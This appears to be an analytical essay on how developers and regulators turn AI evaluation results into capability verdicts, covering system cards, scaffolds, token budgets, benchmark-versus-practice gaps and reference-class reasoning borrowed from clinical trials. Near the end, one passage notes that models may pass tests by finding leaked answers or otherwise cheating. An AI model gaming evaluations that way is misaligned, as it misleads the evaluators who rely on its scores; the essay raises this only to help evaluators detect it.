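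Regulators also can't always use a profile to tell which of two models is more dangerous, which is what Jin and colleagues want to help them do. If one model knows more and the other refuses less, the regulator has to decide how much each entry matters. The grading model that scored severity and resistance ranked answers in roughly the same order as three human experts, but its scores were about 18 points higher for severity and 24 points higher for resistance, on a scale of 100. Jin and colleagues therefore use the scores to rank models, not to measure absolute risk, so a regulator couldn't simply set a limit of, say, 50 points.

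### What developers report

Whenever AI companies release a major model, they have to reach verdicts from mixed results. They usually publish these verdicts in a *system card*, a document that describes the model's tests and safeguards. Recent verdicts are mostly categories rather than probabilities.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, includes levels called High and Critical. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra met this threshold, a plain claim that the model has the capability.

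The scores behind such a verdict can be very uneven. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder benchmark. The average is about 60%, but it has little to do with the threshold, because a model that can break into 39% of well-protected systems can break into many of them.

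Probabilities are harder to combine when a model can satisfy a rule by meeting either of two conditions. If each condition had a probability of 0.3, the probability that the model met at least one could range from 0.3 to 0.6, depending on how much the conditions overlap. OpenAI avoids this calculation when it can show directly that a model meets one condition, but not when the evidence for both is uncertain.

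For its next models, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess a threshold from "additional informational assessments". This resembles choosing a reference class by rule, since some results count towards the rating and others provide context. The rating is again a category for each type of risk. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both new models, Astra and Sol, Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks, but only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement.

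Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model had reached the lower of two levels of chemical and biological capability, CB-1, and fell short of the higher one, CB-2, with some uncertainty. "Some uncertainty" could mean a 5% or a 30% probability that the model had reached CB-2. A company that adds safeguards when that probability exceeds 10% would add them in the second case but not the first. Nobody can later score the phrase for accuracy, as they could score a probability.

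Evaluators can also reach a verdict by comparing a model with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new concerning alignment properties. The reference class here has one member, Claude Fable 5. The comparison is reasonable if risk rises with general ability, but a model with lower general ability can still be better at one dangerous task, so the additional tests matter.

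Companies sometimes act before concluding that a model has reached a capability threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, although it had not concluded that it had. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning tests, which should trigger a response before a model reaches a critical level of capability.

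Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. On this view, test results alone can show that a model has reached CB-1, but concluding that it falls short of CB-2 also requires an assumption about how much more capability better elicitation would reveal.

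System cards do include single numbers, but as measures of ability. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reviews by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, have sections on Anthropic's and OpenAI's own versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Converting an index value into the probability of a particular capability requires a further step, like the one in the previous section.

### What a decision needs

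The obvious objection to giving no single number is that a company must either add safeguards or not, so it eventually has to reach one answer from the results. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI, makes this case in its proposal *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*. It accepts that a single figure loses information but considers one necessary in many cases for practical reasons. Irregular plots a model's success rate against task difficulty and defines the model's capability level as the difficulty at which the curve falls to a preset rate, such as 10%.

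The level depends heavily on the preset rate. On the scale from the previous section, a model with an ability of 150 on tasks with a slope of 0.1 has a level of 150 if the rate is 50%, and 172 if it is 10%. The level also isn't the probability that the model is dangerous. Irregular adds a separate threat analysis, in which a model poses a risk if it has any one of several combinations of capabilities.

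However, a decision may need only a rule that works without an exact probability. Suppose safeguards have a fixed cost and would prevent a known loss if the model has the capability. The company should add them if the probability of the capability claim is greater than the cost divided by the loss. This threshold is 10% if the loss is ten times the cost, and 40% if the loss is two and a half times the cost. The table applies both thresholds to the answers from the track-record example.

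| Method | Probability | Act above 10% | Act above 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.30 | Yes | No |
| Class 1 or class 3 alone | 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
| Class 2 alone | 0.20 | Yes | No |
| Maximum entropy, two outcomes | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum entropy, three outcomes | 0.33 | Yes | No |
| Thorn's rule, extended to three classes | 0.36 | Yes | No |
| Base-rate rule | 0.75 | Yes | Yes |
| Kyburg's interval | 0.11 to 0.75 | Yes | Undecided |

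With a threshold of 10%, every probability from 0.11 to 0.75 leads to the same decision, so the company can act without choosing between the methods. With a threshold of 40%, the decision depends on the method. An evaluator can therefore check first whether the choice of method changes the decision, and spend money on more tests only if it does.

The agreement at 10% is not completely secure, because two earlier variations gave lower figures. The lower end of Kyburg's interval was 0.09 at the 99% level, and Thorn's rule gave 0.02 with 900 old models added.

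When the threshold lies inside the interval, the company needs a further rule. Kyburg's approach excludes an option only if another is better throughout the interval, so at a threshold of 40% it permits either adding safeguards or leaving them out. Peden calls Kyburg's decision theory "fairly inchoate", and in his thesis he uses Kyburg's system to develop an alternative to the standard theory that people should maximize expected utility.

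A cautious company could minimize its worst expected loss. If the loss from an unprotected release is 100, safeguards at the 40% threshold cost 40. Without them, the expected loss could be as high as 75, so the company should add them. It could instead minimize its greatest possible *regret*, the expected amount by which its choice is worse than the alternative. If the probability is really 0.11, safeguards cost 29 more than they save. If it is 0.75, leaving them out costs 35 more than adding them. The company should again add them, but this rule supports safeguards only up to a threshold of 43%, the middle of the interval, while the worst-loss rule supports them up to 75%.

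A debate about Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, produced a related proposal. Apollo had described an "evals gap" between the tests available and those that safety decisions require. In a LessWrong forum discussion, *Development and interpretation of evals is complicated*, one participant doubted how much anyone could conclude from tests that observe only a model's behavior. The respondent agreed that such tests can't give strict guarantees about what future elicitation will reveal, but argued that evaluators could forecast a distribution of capabilities. For example, they could predict what a model could do if someone spent a million dollars improving its performance four years later. If the 95% upper bound of the forecast crossed an agreed level, the developer would treat the model differently.

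This rule still sets a threshold on a single probability. If the forecast puts a 5% probability above the upper bound, the bound is above the agreed level exactly when the probability of exceeding that level is more than 5%. Suppose the target tasks have a difficulty of 148, and a model's estimated ability is 146, with a 90% interval from 143 to 149. The upper bound is above 148, so the developer should act under this rule, although the probability that the model's ability is at least 148 is only 14%.

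The rule therefore depends on the upper tail of the forecast, which is the hardest part to estimate. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that evaluations can reliably forecast future capabilities. The reply in the Apollo debate was that evaluators should measure the error in their earlier forecasts and allow for it. Epoch AI's September 2026 trend shows why this is necessary, since Claude Fable 5.2 reached the top of the trend's 90% prediction interval about two months later.

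Acting on the upper end also changes developers' incentives. An untested model has an interval from 0 to 1, so the rule always requires safeguards for it. The developer can avoid them only by producing evidence, which is a good incentive. But a developer could also lower the upper end by leaving out the class with the highest frequency. If the evaluator in the track-record example used only class 2, the upper end would fall from 0.75 to 0.33, and the company would no longer add safeguards at the 40% threshold. To prevent this, the company would have to fix the list of relevant results before anyone sees them, or let an outside evaluator choose it.

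## How much results change with task, elicitation and date

The choice of reference class matters only if the classes have different frequencies. In the track-record example, the frequencies range from 0.20 to 0.60, but those numbers are made up. Most of the evidence on real differences dates from 2026, when several groups tested the same models under different conditions or compared benchmark scores with performance on practical work.

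### The lag in published tests

Academic papers often test models that are already out of date. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured by how much. They searched a research database for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. They used a language model to help pick out the 18,574 that tested a named model on tasks in fields such as medicine, law, coding, education and science. They then used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test.

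For the 12,668 papers that could be placed on the scale, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 where the best model scores 50%, a model 10.45 points behind should score about 26%.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text reported when testing took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. The median gap would be 3.83 points if they assumed a year instead, and 14.84 points if they assumed that testing happened on the day of publication. The second figure is also roughly how far behind the tested model was by the time readers saw the paper.

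In the 746 papers that stated a usable date and tested a model with an index value, the median gap was 3.52 points, which would lower the expected score in the example only from 50% to 41%. Papers that report dates may differ from those that don't, so 3.52 may not be right for the whole literature. But it doesn't depend on guessed dates, and it suggests that 10.45 could be much too high. In all of these estimates, the typical paper tests a model below the frontier.

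Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of about the models tested. Someone who applies such a conclusion to a new model is using older and often weaker models as the reference class, perhaps without knowing it.

The audit measured the distance between models and didn't repeat any of the tests, so it doesn't show how many conclusions would change with a better model. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate the possible effect with SWE-Bench Verified. They start from a score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and multiply it by nine factors for weaker set-ups, such as having no tools. The result is 9.9%, or about 12% of the original score.

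This figure is only an illustration, as they acknowledge. Four of the nine factors also involve a change of model. For example, the factor for agent software, 0.53, comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those four factors multiply to 0.29, so much of the apparent loss from poor elicitation could come from using weaker models. Multiplying the factors also assumes they don't affect each other.

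### Different agent software

A fair test of elicitation gives the same model the same tasks under different set-ups. Many of these tests compare agent software, which researchers often call a scaffold or harness. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, checked whether its own fairly general agent software was limiting models' performance. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares that software with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimized for their own models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with METR's software in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results. GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

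Larger tests on coding tasks have also found that changing the agent program mostly has small effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports results for three models, each with three agent programs, on 642 tasks. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six comparisons between programs showed a significant difference, of 1.7 percentage points. The third model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one program than with the other two.

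The effect can be much larger on other tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three agent programs on GAIA's general assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst programs after Starace excluded runs affected by a software defect. With those runs counted as failures, the difference was 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 6 points, some of which could be chance.

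Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on agent software, but the results didn't support this. The 28-point difference may not be due to the software's design alone, because the programs also had different tools. The one that did worst with Opus had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor.

Small samples can also make the effect of agent software look larger than it is. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the agent software moved GPT-4o's success rate by 27 percentage points, but this was a difference of only four tasks out of 15. Random variation in a single attempt amounted to about two tasks.

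A model can get the same average score with two programs but solve different tasks with each. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports an example from CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce published studies from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of 39 tasks with each of two programs, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. So it solved six tasks with only the first program, six with only the second, and 38 of the 39 with at least one. Results would probably also vary on some tasks across repeated attempts with one program, but either score alone could still understate what the model can do.

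*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) estimates that, across 166 runs of coding agents, differences between models accounted for 53% of the variation in ability and differences between agent programs for 38%. These shares are hard to separate when a program has run with only one model. Among models and programs that each appeared in at least two combinations, the shares were 81% and 14%, although the share for programs could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Changing the program reversed the ranking of two models in only 2 of 15 comparisons, and both gaps were small. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) also finds that the model matters more than the agent program on scientific tasks.

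Rankings are less stable on some other benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues estimated the agreement between programs at 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, far above their figure for Online-Mind2Web. An evaluator therefore can't use the same correction for agent software on every kind of task.

### Larger token budgets

Evaluators usually limit how much work a model can do on each task, often by capping the number of *tokens*, the words and parts of words that it reads and writes. Agent software affects how quickly a model uses up its tokens. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that a model's efficiency on a benchmark sometimes varied a hundredfold depending on the software. With inefficient software and a tight limit, a model could therefore fail a task that it would complete with more tokens.

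In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks, using the same basic agent software. They also let the models submit several answers to each task. The table shows the average gains in percentage points, except for HealthBench's gain from a larger budget, which is in benchmark points because HealthBench gives partial credit.

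| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

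The two gains overlap, so we can't add them together. The FrontierMath figure is also imprecise, since it comes from only 12 problems.

Repeated submissions raised scores partly because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. That is realistic only when someone can recognize the right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many fields, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but 9.3 points when it wasn't. Someone using the model to answer an open question would not have this feedback.

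The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that token budgets have a large effect on results in cybersecurity. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model's time horizon at an 80% success rate was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. An earlier study with Irregular, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Attempts at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, which a determined user could easily afford.

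METR raised the token budget for Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million on software tasks, and the time horizon barely changed. METR started with a higher budget than AISI and used different tasks, so this doesn't contradict AISI's results. More tokens help most when the original budget was too small and the model can check its own work, for example by running code.

A small token budget is most likely to lower results on long tasks. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. The same budget could therefore be more than enough for the shorter tasks in the track-record example and far too small for the long ones. If so, an evaluator who attributed the failures to the length of the tasks would be mistaking an effect of elicitation for an effect of the task.

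Reasoning settings matter too, but their effect also depends on the model and the task, as it did for o1 and o3-mini on GAIA.

### Benchmark success and practical work

A benchmark can also measure something easier than the work it represents. SWE-Bench Verified uses real problems from open-source software projects and checks each solution with automated tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the test results with the judgments of project maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each solution.

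The maintainers also reviewed some of the original human solutions, which the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the automated scores on average, and about half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been accepted. A model with an automated score of 60% and an average gap would have an adjusted approval rate of about 36%. The claim that this model can solve most tasks would therefore be true if solving a task means passing the tests, but false if it means producing a solution that maintainers would accept.

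Part of this gap comes from how the models were tested. They had one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments, which human programmers usually can. Some solutions didn't fix the problem or broke other code, but others had only stylistic faults. METR thinks better prompting could correct many of the remaining problems. The gap therefore reflects both a change in the standard of success and elicitation that was weak for the new standard.

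The difference may be greater when nobody can write an automatic test for success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on model use, plus a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

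The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions. Their papers received overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and the reviewers rejected both. The agents gave up on their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and spent less than half of the money for model use, so a larger budget alone would probably not have helped. These agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and found nearly all the same faults.

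This evidence is useful but covers only two papers. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Stronger models have come out since, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and might do better.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) cites these results and describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The two projects suggest that a gap exists, but they can't show that it is growing, because they took place at about the same time. METR's comparison offers weak evidence of growth. Automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted approval rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best when released, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

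Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues write in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can also understate what models do in practice, partly because evaluators run them with low budgets and short time limits. In the paper's first experiment, an agent developed a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention. An evaluator therefore can't assume that practical performance is always lower than a benchmark score suggests.

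### New models and better elicitation

The difference between an old result and a new one can come from better models, better elicitation or both. In a study by Pimpale and colleagues, cited by Starace, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-Bench Verified with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 80.8%. Better elicitation of the older model could have closed 29 points of the 48-point gap between the first and last scores, so crediting the whole gap to the newer model could overstate its improvement. This split between elicitation and model improvement is only approximate because the Opus score came from a different set-up.

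If these tasks were the target class, better elicitation alone would have turned the capability claim about Claude 3.5 Sonnet from false to true.

Evaluators have to keep elicitation fixed to measure the effect of new models. Using a constant budget of 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated that the cybersecurity time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate was 8 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend.

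In AISI's results, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased frontier models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, new models would take about 13 months to achieve the same sevenfold increase at the lower budget. Progress was faster among models from the past year, with the time horizon doubling every 67 to 91 days according to The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. At that rate, the same increase would take about six to eight months.

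Newer models gain more from large token budgets, so the two effects aren't independent. AISI estimates that progress over the past year was about 60% faster when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An evaluator who measured the benefit of extra tokens on an old model and applied it to a new one would probably underestimate the new model. AISI also found that new models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

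### Which differences evaluators can correct

These studies used different models and measures, so we can rank the differences only roughly. The type of task seems to matter most. In the same research projects, agents completed all the engineering but failed to produce an acceptable paper. Even among the coding tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 0.3% for the agent software. The model's share would probably be higher if the comparison had included older or weaker models.

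New models also make a large difference over several years. In AISI's tests, the success rate of the best models on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. Changing the agent software usually has a smaller effect, but a budget that is far too small can hide several months of progress, or even a year.

Model age is the easiest of these differences to correct for using published information. If a paper names the exact model, the model's release date is public, and often so is its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose a model scoring 140 solved 40% of a set of tasks, and a new model scores 150. If the tasks have a slope of 0.1, the new model should solve about 64% of them. This corrects for average ability but not for a model's particular strengths and weaknesses.

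Evaluators can rarely correct for elicitation in the same way, because papers leave out the necessary details. Among the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could examine, 21.2% of those on models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on, and 5.6% of those on models that could use tools reported whether the models had access to them. Only about 1% reported every setting that applied. A missing token limit is particularly hard to correct for, since the reader can't tell whether the model ran out of tokens or was unable to do the task.

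Correcting for the task usually requires new data. METR's 24-point gap might help an evaluator interpret other SWE-Bench Verified scores, but the evaluator would have no good reason to subtract 24 points from a score in medicine or cybersecurity. For those fields, someone would have to collect both benchmark results and expert judgments of the same kind of work.

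## Whether criteria of relevance can be principled

An evaluator who corrects an old result for the model's age but not for its agent software treats age as relevant and software as irrelevant. Someone else could do the opposite. A criterion of relevance should give people a reason to accept one of these choices, and three tests for such a criterion seem reasonable. The evaluator should be able to choose it before seeing which answer it gives, because otherwise a company could keep whichever results suit it. Two analysts who apply it to the same data should get about the same answer. Using it should also make predictions more accurate, since a rule that always chose the alphabetically first class would pass the first two tests.

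### Dividing until nothing changes

The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed a purely statistical criterion in 1971. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, explains it as follows. A factor C is relevant to an outcome B within a class A if

P(B given A and C) ≠ P(B given A)

We start with the widest class and divide it by every relevant factor and no irrelevant ones. The resulting classes are *homogeneous*, meaning that no further factor would change the frequency. We then use the broadest homogeneous class that contains our case, so that we don't throw away data needlessly.

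This would be an excellent criterion if we had unlimited data, but with limited data we cannot confirm that a class is homogeneous, as Roth and Tolbert (2025) point out, because the definition covers every possible way of dividing it. For capability claims, finding a fully homogeneous class would also require already knowing the answer. Once a model exists, whether it can do the target tasks under a given set-up is settled, so such a class would contain only capable models or only incapable ones. Salmon therefore accepted a weaker standard, under which we divide only by the factors we know to be relevant.

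Small samples make those factors hard to identify. Class 1 in the track-record example has 40 models, of which 24 are capable. Suppose we split it in half by something irrelevant, such as whether the model's name has an even number of letters. The halves will contain the same number of capable models only about a quarter of the time. Taken literally, Salmon's definition would therefore count about three quarters of such irrelevant factors as relevant.

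We could instead require a statistically significant difference, but then we would miss real factors. If the true frequencies in the two halves were 0.7 and 0.5, a test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 180 models.

Some researchers have proposed automatic ways to balance these errors. The legal scholar Edward Cheng discussed the case of Charles Shonubi, who was caught at a New York airport with 427.7 grams of heroin after at least seven earlier smuggling trips. To estimate how much he had smuggled in total, the court had data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. Cheng asked why this was the right class, rather than all smugglers at that airport or all Nigerian smugglers at any airport. He suggested choosing between classes with the Akaike information criterion, a formula that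 favors statistical models that fit the data well but applies a penalty for each extra parameter. Franklin, in *The Objective Bayesian Conceptualisation of Proof and Reference Class Problems*, looks to data-mining methods that select the features most useful for prediction.

These methods do well on the first two tests, because analysts can choose the formula in advance and will get the same answer if they start with the same list of factors. But the answer depends on that list. In large samples, an irrelevant yes-or-no factor passes Akaike's criterion about 16% of the time, so an analyst who tries twenty of them should expect to keep about three. Someone who wants a particular answer could keep adding factors until one moved the result toward it.

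### Checklists from drug trials

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they reuse data from an old trial. If that trial gave the standard treatment to similar patients, researchers can add their data to the new trial's control group and assign fewer new patients to it. In 1976, the statistician Stuart Pocock set out six conditions for doing this. The table pairs each condition with a rough counterpart for AI tests, where tasks correspond to patients and elicitation to treatment.

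| Pocock's condition | Counterpart for AI results |
|---|---|
| The old group received the same, precisely defined treatment | Same prompts, tools, agent software, reasoning settings, attempts and token budget |
| It came from a recent trial with the same entry rules | Recent test with the same rules for including tasks |
| Researchers measured outcomes in the same way | Same scoring method and standard of success |
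| Important patient characteristics were similar | Similar mix of task types, lengths and difficulties |
| The same organization ran the trial, with largely the same investigators | Same evaluation team and testing environment |
| Nothing else suggests that results would differ | No leaked questions, changes in how the provider runs the model, or other known differences |

Pocock's control patients received the same treatment in both trials, whereas AI evaluators often borrow results from a different model. Strictly applied, his conditions therefore let evaluators combine tests of one model but not add results from its predecessor. They would exclude every class in the track-record example, since each consists of other models. According to *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making*, Pocock intended the conditions for adding old patients to a new randomized control group,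 though officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes cite them more widely. The equivalent for AI would be using old results to supplement new tests, not replace them.

There are sensible reasons for the conditions. Gore (1981), in *Assessing Clinical Trials*, explains that the earlier trial should be recent because diseases and responses to treatment can change. The earlier patients should also have been in a trial, because patients tend to do better in trials than in ordinary care. *A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials* adds that as diagnostic equipment becomes more sensitive, patients classed at a given stage of a disease may be less ill than patients at the same stage used to be. Similarly, when a benchmark's makers remove broken questions, later models will score higher on a test with the same name.

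However, trials can look alike and still give different results. Gore reports that Pocock examined 19 pairs of consecutive trials that shared a treatment and in which researchers might have considered reusing patients. In four pairs, survival on the shared treatment differed significantly at the 2% level. Chance alone would produce four or more such differences only about once in 2,000 times. The pairs were unselected, so some may not have met all six conditions, but the result still suggests that unrecorded differences between trials are common. *Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy* similarly cites Schneiderman's observation that using old controls comes close to assuming we already know everything that determines how patients respond.

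Few old data sets meet the conditions exactly, so *Summarising salient information on historical controls* (Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues, 2020) replaces the conditions with questions about how researchers measured outcomes, which patients they included, and how the disease and its treatment have changed. The paper applies the questions to a comparison between a 329-patient trial of the cancer drug cetuximab and 66 patients who had received standard care at three of the same hospitals. The answers showed that the report on the 66 patients didn't describe their characteristics, and that overall survival was the only outcome available. This is more informative than rejecting the data. But two analysts can give the same answers and still disagree about how much weight the old data deserve, so the more flexible checklist does worse on the second test.

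Regulators have dealt with this partly by asking researchers to commit to their choices early. *Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data* recommends setting the criteria for including patients before searching old records. In *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), the FDA summarizes its January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials, including trials that borrow earlier data. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) describes the guidance as asking researchers to justify their priors, build in safeguards for borrowing, and work out in advance how the design would perform.

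An evaluator can do the last of these with the earlier example of a predecessor that solved 12 of 40 tasks. Suppose the evaluator will test a new model on ten tasks and judge it capable if the probability of the capability claim is at least 0.5. Without borrowing, the model needs five successes. If the predecessor's results count at a quarter weight, it needs seven. A model with a true success rate of 30% would then pass 1% of the time instead of 15%, but a model with a true rate of 60% would pass only 38% of the time instead of 83%. The evaluator can publish these figures before testing starts. They show how a wrong judgment about the predecessor's relevance would affect the error rates, though not whether the predecessor is relevant.

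### Causal knowledge

With a checklist, every difference is a possible reason to exclude old data. With enough causal knowledge, we can sometimes correct for a difference instead. The computer scientists Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl worked out when this is possible. They draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and mark every variable that may behave differently in the new setting. We can correct an old result for the new setting if the available measurements let us account for all the marked differences that affect the outcome.

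In one of their examples, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect at each age, and we want to know its average effect in New York, where the mix of ages is different. If age is the only relevant difference, we multiply the effect at each age in Los Angeles by the share of New Yorkers of that age and add up the results.

The same calculation works for AI tests. Suppose 80% of the tasks in a benchmark are short and 20% are long, and a model solves 70% of the short ones and 20% of the long ones, for a score of 60%. If only 25% of the target tasks are short, we should expect it to solve 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 20%, or 32.5% of them. The capability claim would then probably be false, although the benchmark score is above half.

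But suppose the target tasks are just as hard as the benchmark's, and more of them are labeled "long" only because less experienced people timed them. The model should then solve 60% of the target tasks, and the correction would introduce an error. Bareinboim and Pearl discuss a similar case, in which language skills are used as a proxy for age and people in one city learn languages earlier. The test results are identical in both versions of the AI example, so the evaluator has to know why the labels differ to decide whether to correct the results.

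They also proved that their rules are complete, so if the rules give no way to carry a result over, no other method can do it without further assumptions. Two analysts with the same diagram should therefore agree on what can be carried over. The analysts may well draw different diagrams, but they can then argue about a particular arrow instead of a general feeling that some results are more relevant.

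Causal knowledge could also help with overlap classes. Devanesan considers a patient who takes two drugs, where we know only what each drug does alone. The effects might add up, cancel out or cause harm together. He argues that without evidence about how the drugs interact, there is no rational way to set a probability for this patient. That seems too strict for someone who has to make a decision, but he is right that more precise figures for each drug alone wouldn't solve the problem.

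For AI, drawing the diagram means saying what a capability consists of and how it produces test scores, which Jo and Wilson call a theory of capability. To show that the choice of theory matters, they analyzed results from seven open models on eight kinds of task under several theories. One model had the same accuracy on two kinds of task, but its estimated ability under item response theory was lower on one because the questions were easier. In another analysis, they assumed that each task needs certain skills, and poor results at recommending movies lowered the models' estimated social reasoning. When they added world knowledge as a separate skill that the movie task also needs, those estimates rose markedly, although the scores were the same.

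Jo and Wilson don't think any one theory is best. They ask evaluators to publish the theory they used and to check whether the conclusion changes under other plausible ones. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* recommends a similar procedure. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each assumption, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Both proposals pass the first test, because evaluators can do most of these steps before seeing any scores. They help with the second test by making disagreements easier to locate. Whether they improve predictions depends on whether the chosen theory is right, and there is little evidence on that yet.

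### Why a success counts for more than a failure

It is already useful to make the modest causal assumption that poor elicitation can easily hide an ability a model has but can rarely produce success on tasks the model can't do. The definition of a capability claim also supports giving success under a weak set-up more weight than failure. A model that solves well over half of the target tasks under a weak set-up has already met the standard, but one that fails might still succeed under a better set-up.

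One theory that Jo and Wilson describe makes this precise with two quantities. The *slip* probability, s, is the chance that a test-taker with the necessary skills gets a question wrong, and the *guess* probability, g, is the chance that one without them gets it right. We can apply both to a whole test. Then s is the chance that a capable model fails, and g is the chance that an incapable one passes. A pass multiplies the odds of the capability claim by (1 − s)/g, and a failure multiplies them by s/(1 − g). The table uses invented values and the base rate of 0.30 from the track-record example.

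| Test | Slip (s) | Guess (g) | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Strong elicitation | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Weak elicitation, some answers leaked | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Under weak elicitation, a pass nearly triples the probability, while a failure lowers it by only seven points. A failure is strong evidence only if the test was good enough that a capable model would almost certainly have passed. The main exception, shown in the last row, is that a pass is much weaker evidence if models can pass by finding leaked answers or cheating in some other way, so evaluators should examine surprising successes as carefully as failures.

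The track record fits this pattern. Failure under bare prompting lowers the frequency from 0.30 to 0.20, so it is evidence against the capability, but not strong evidence.

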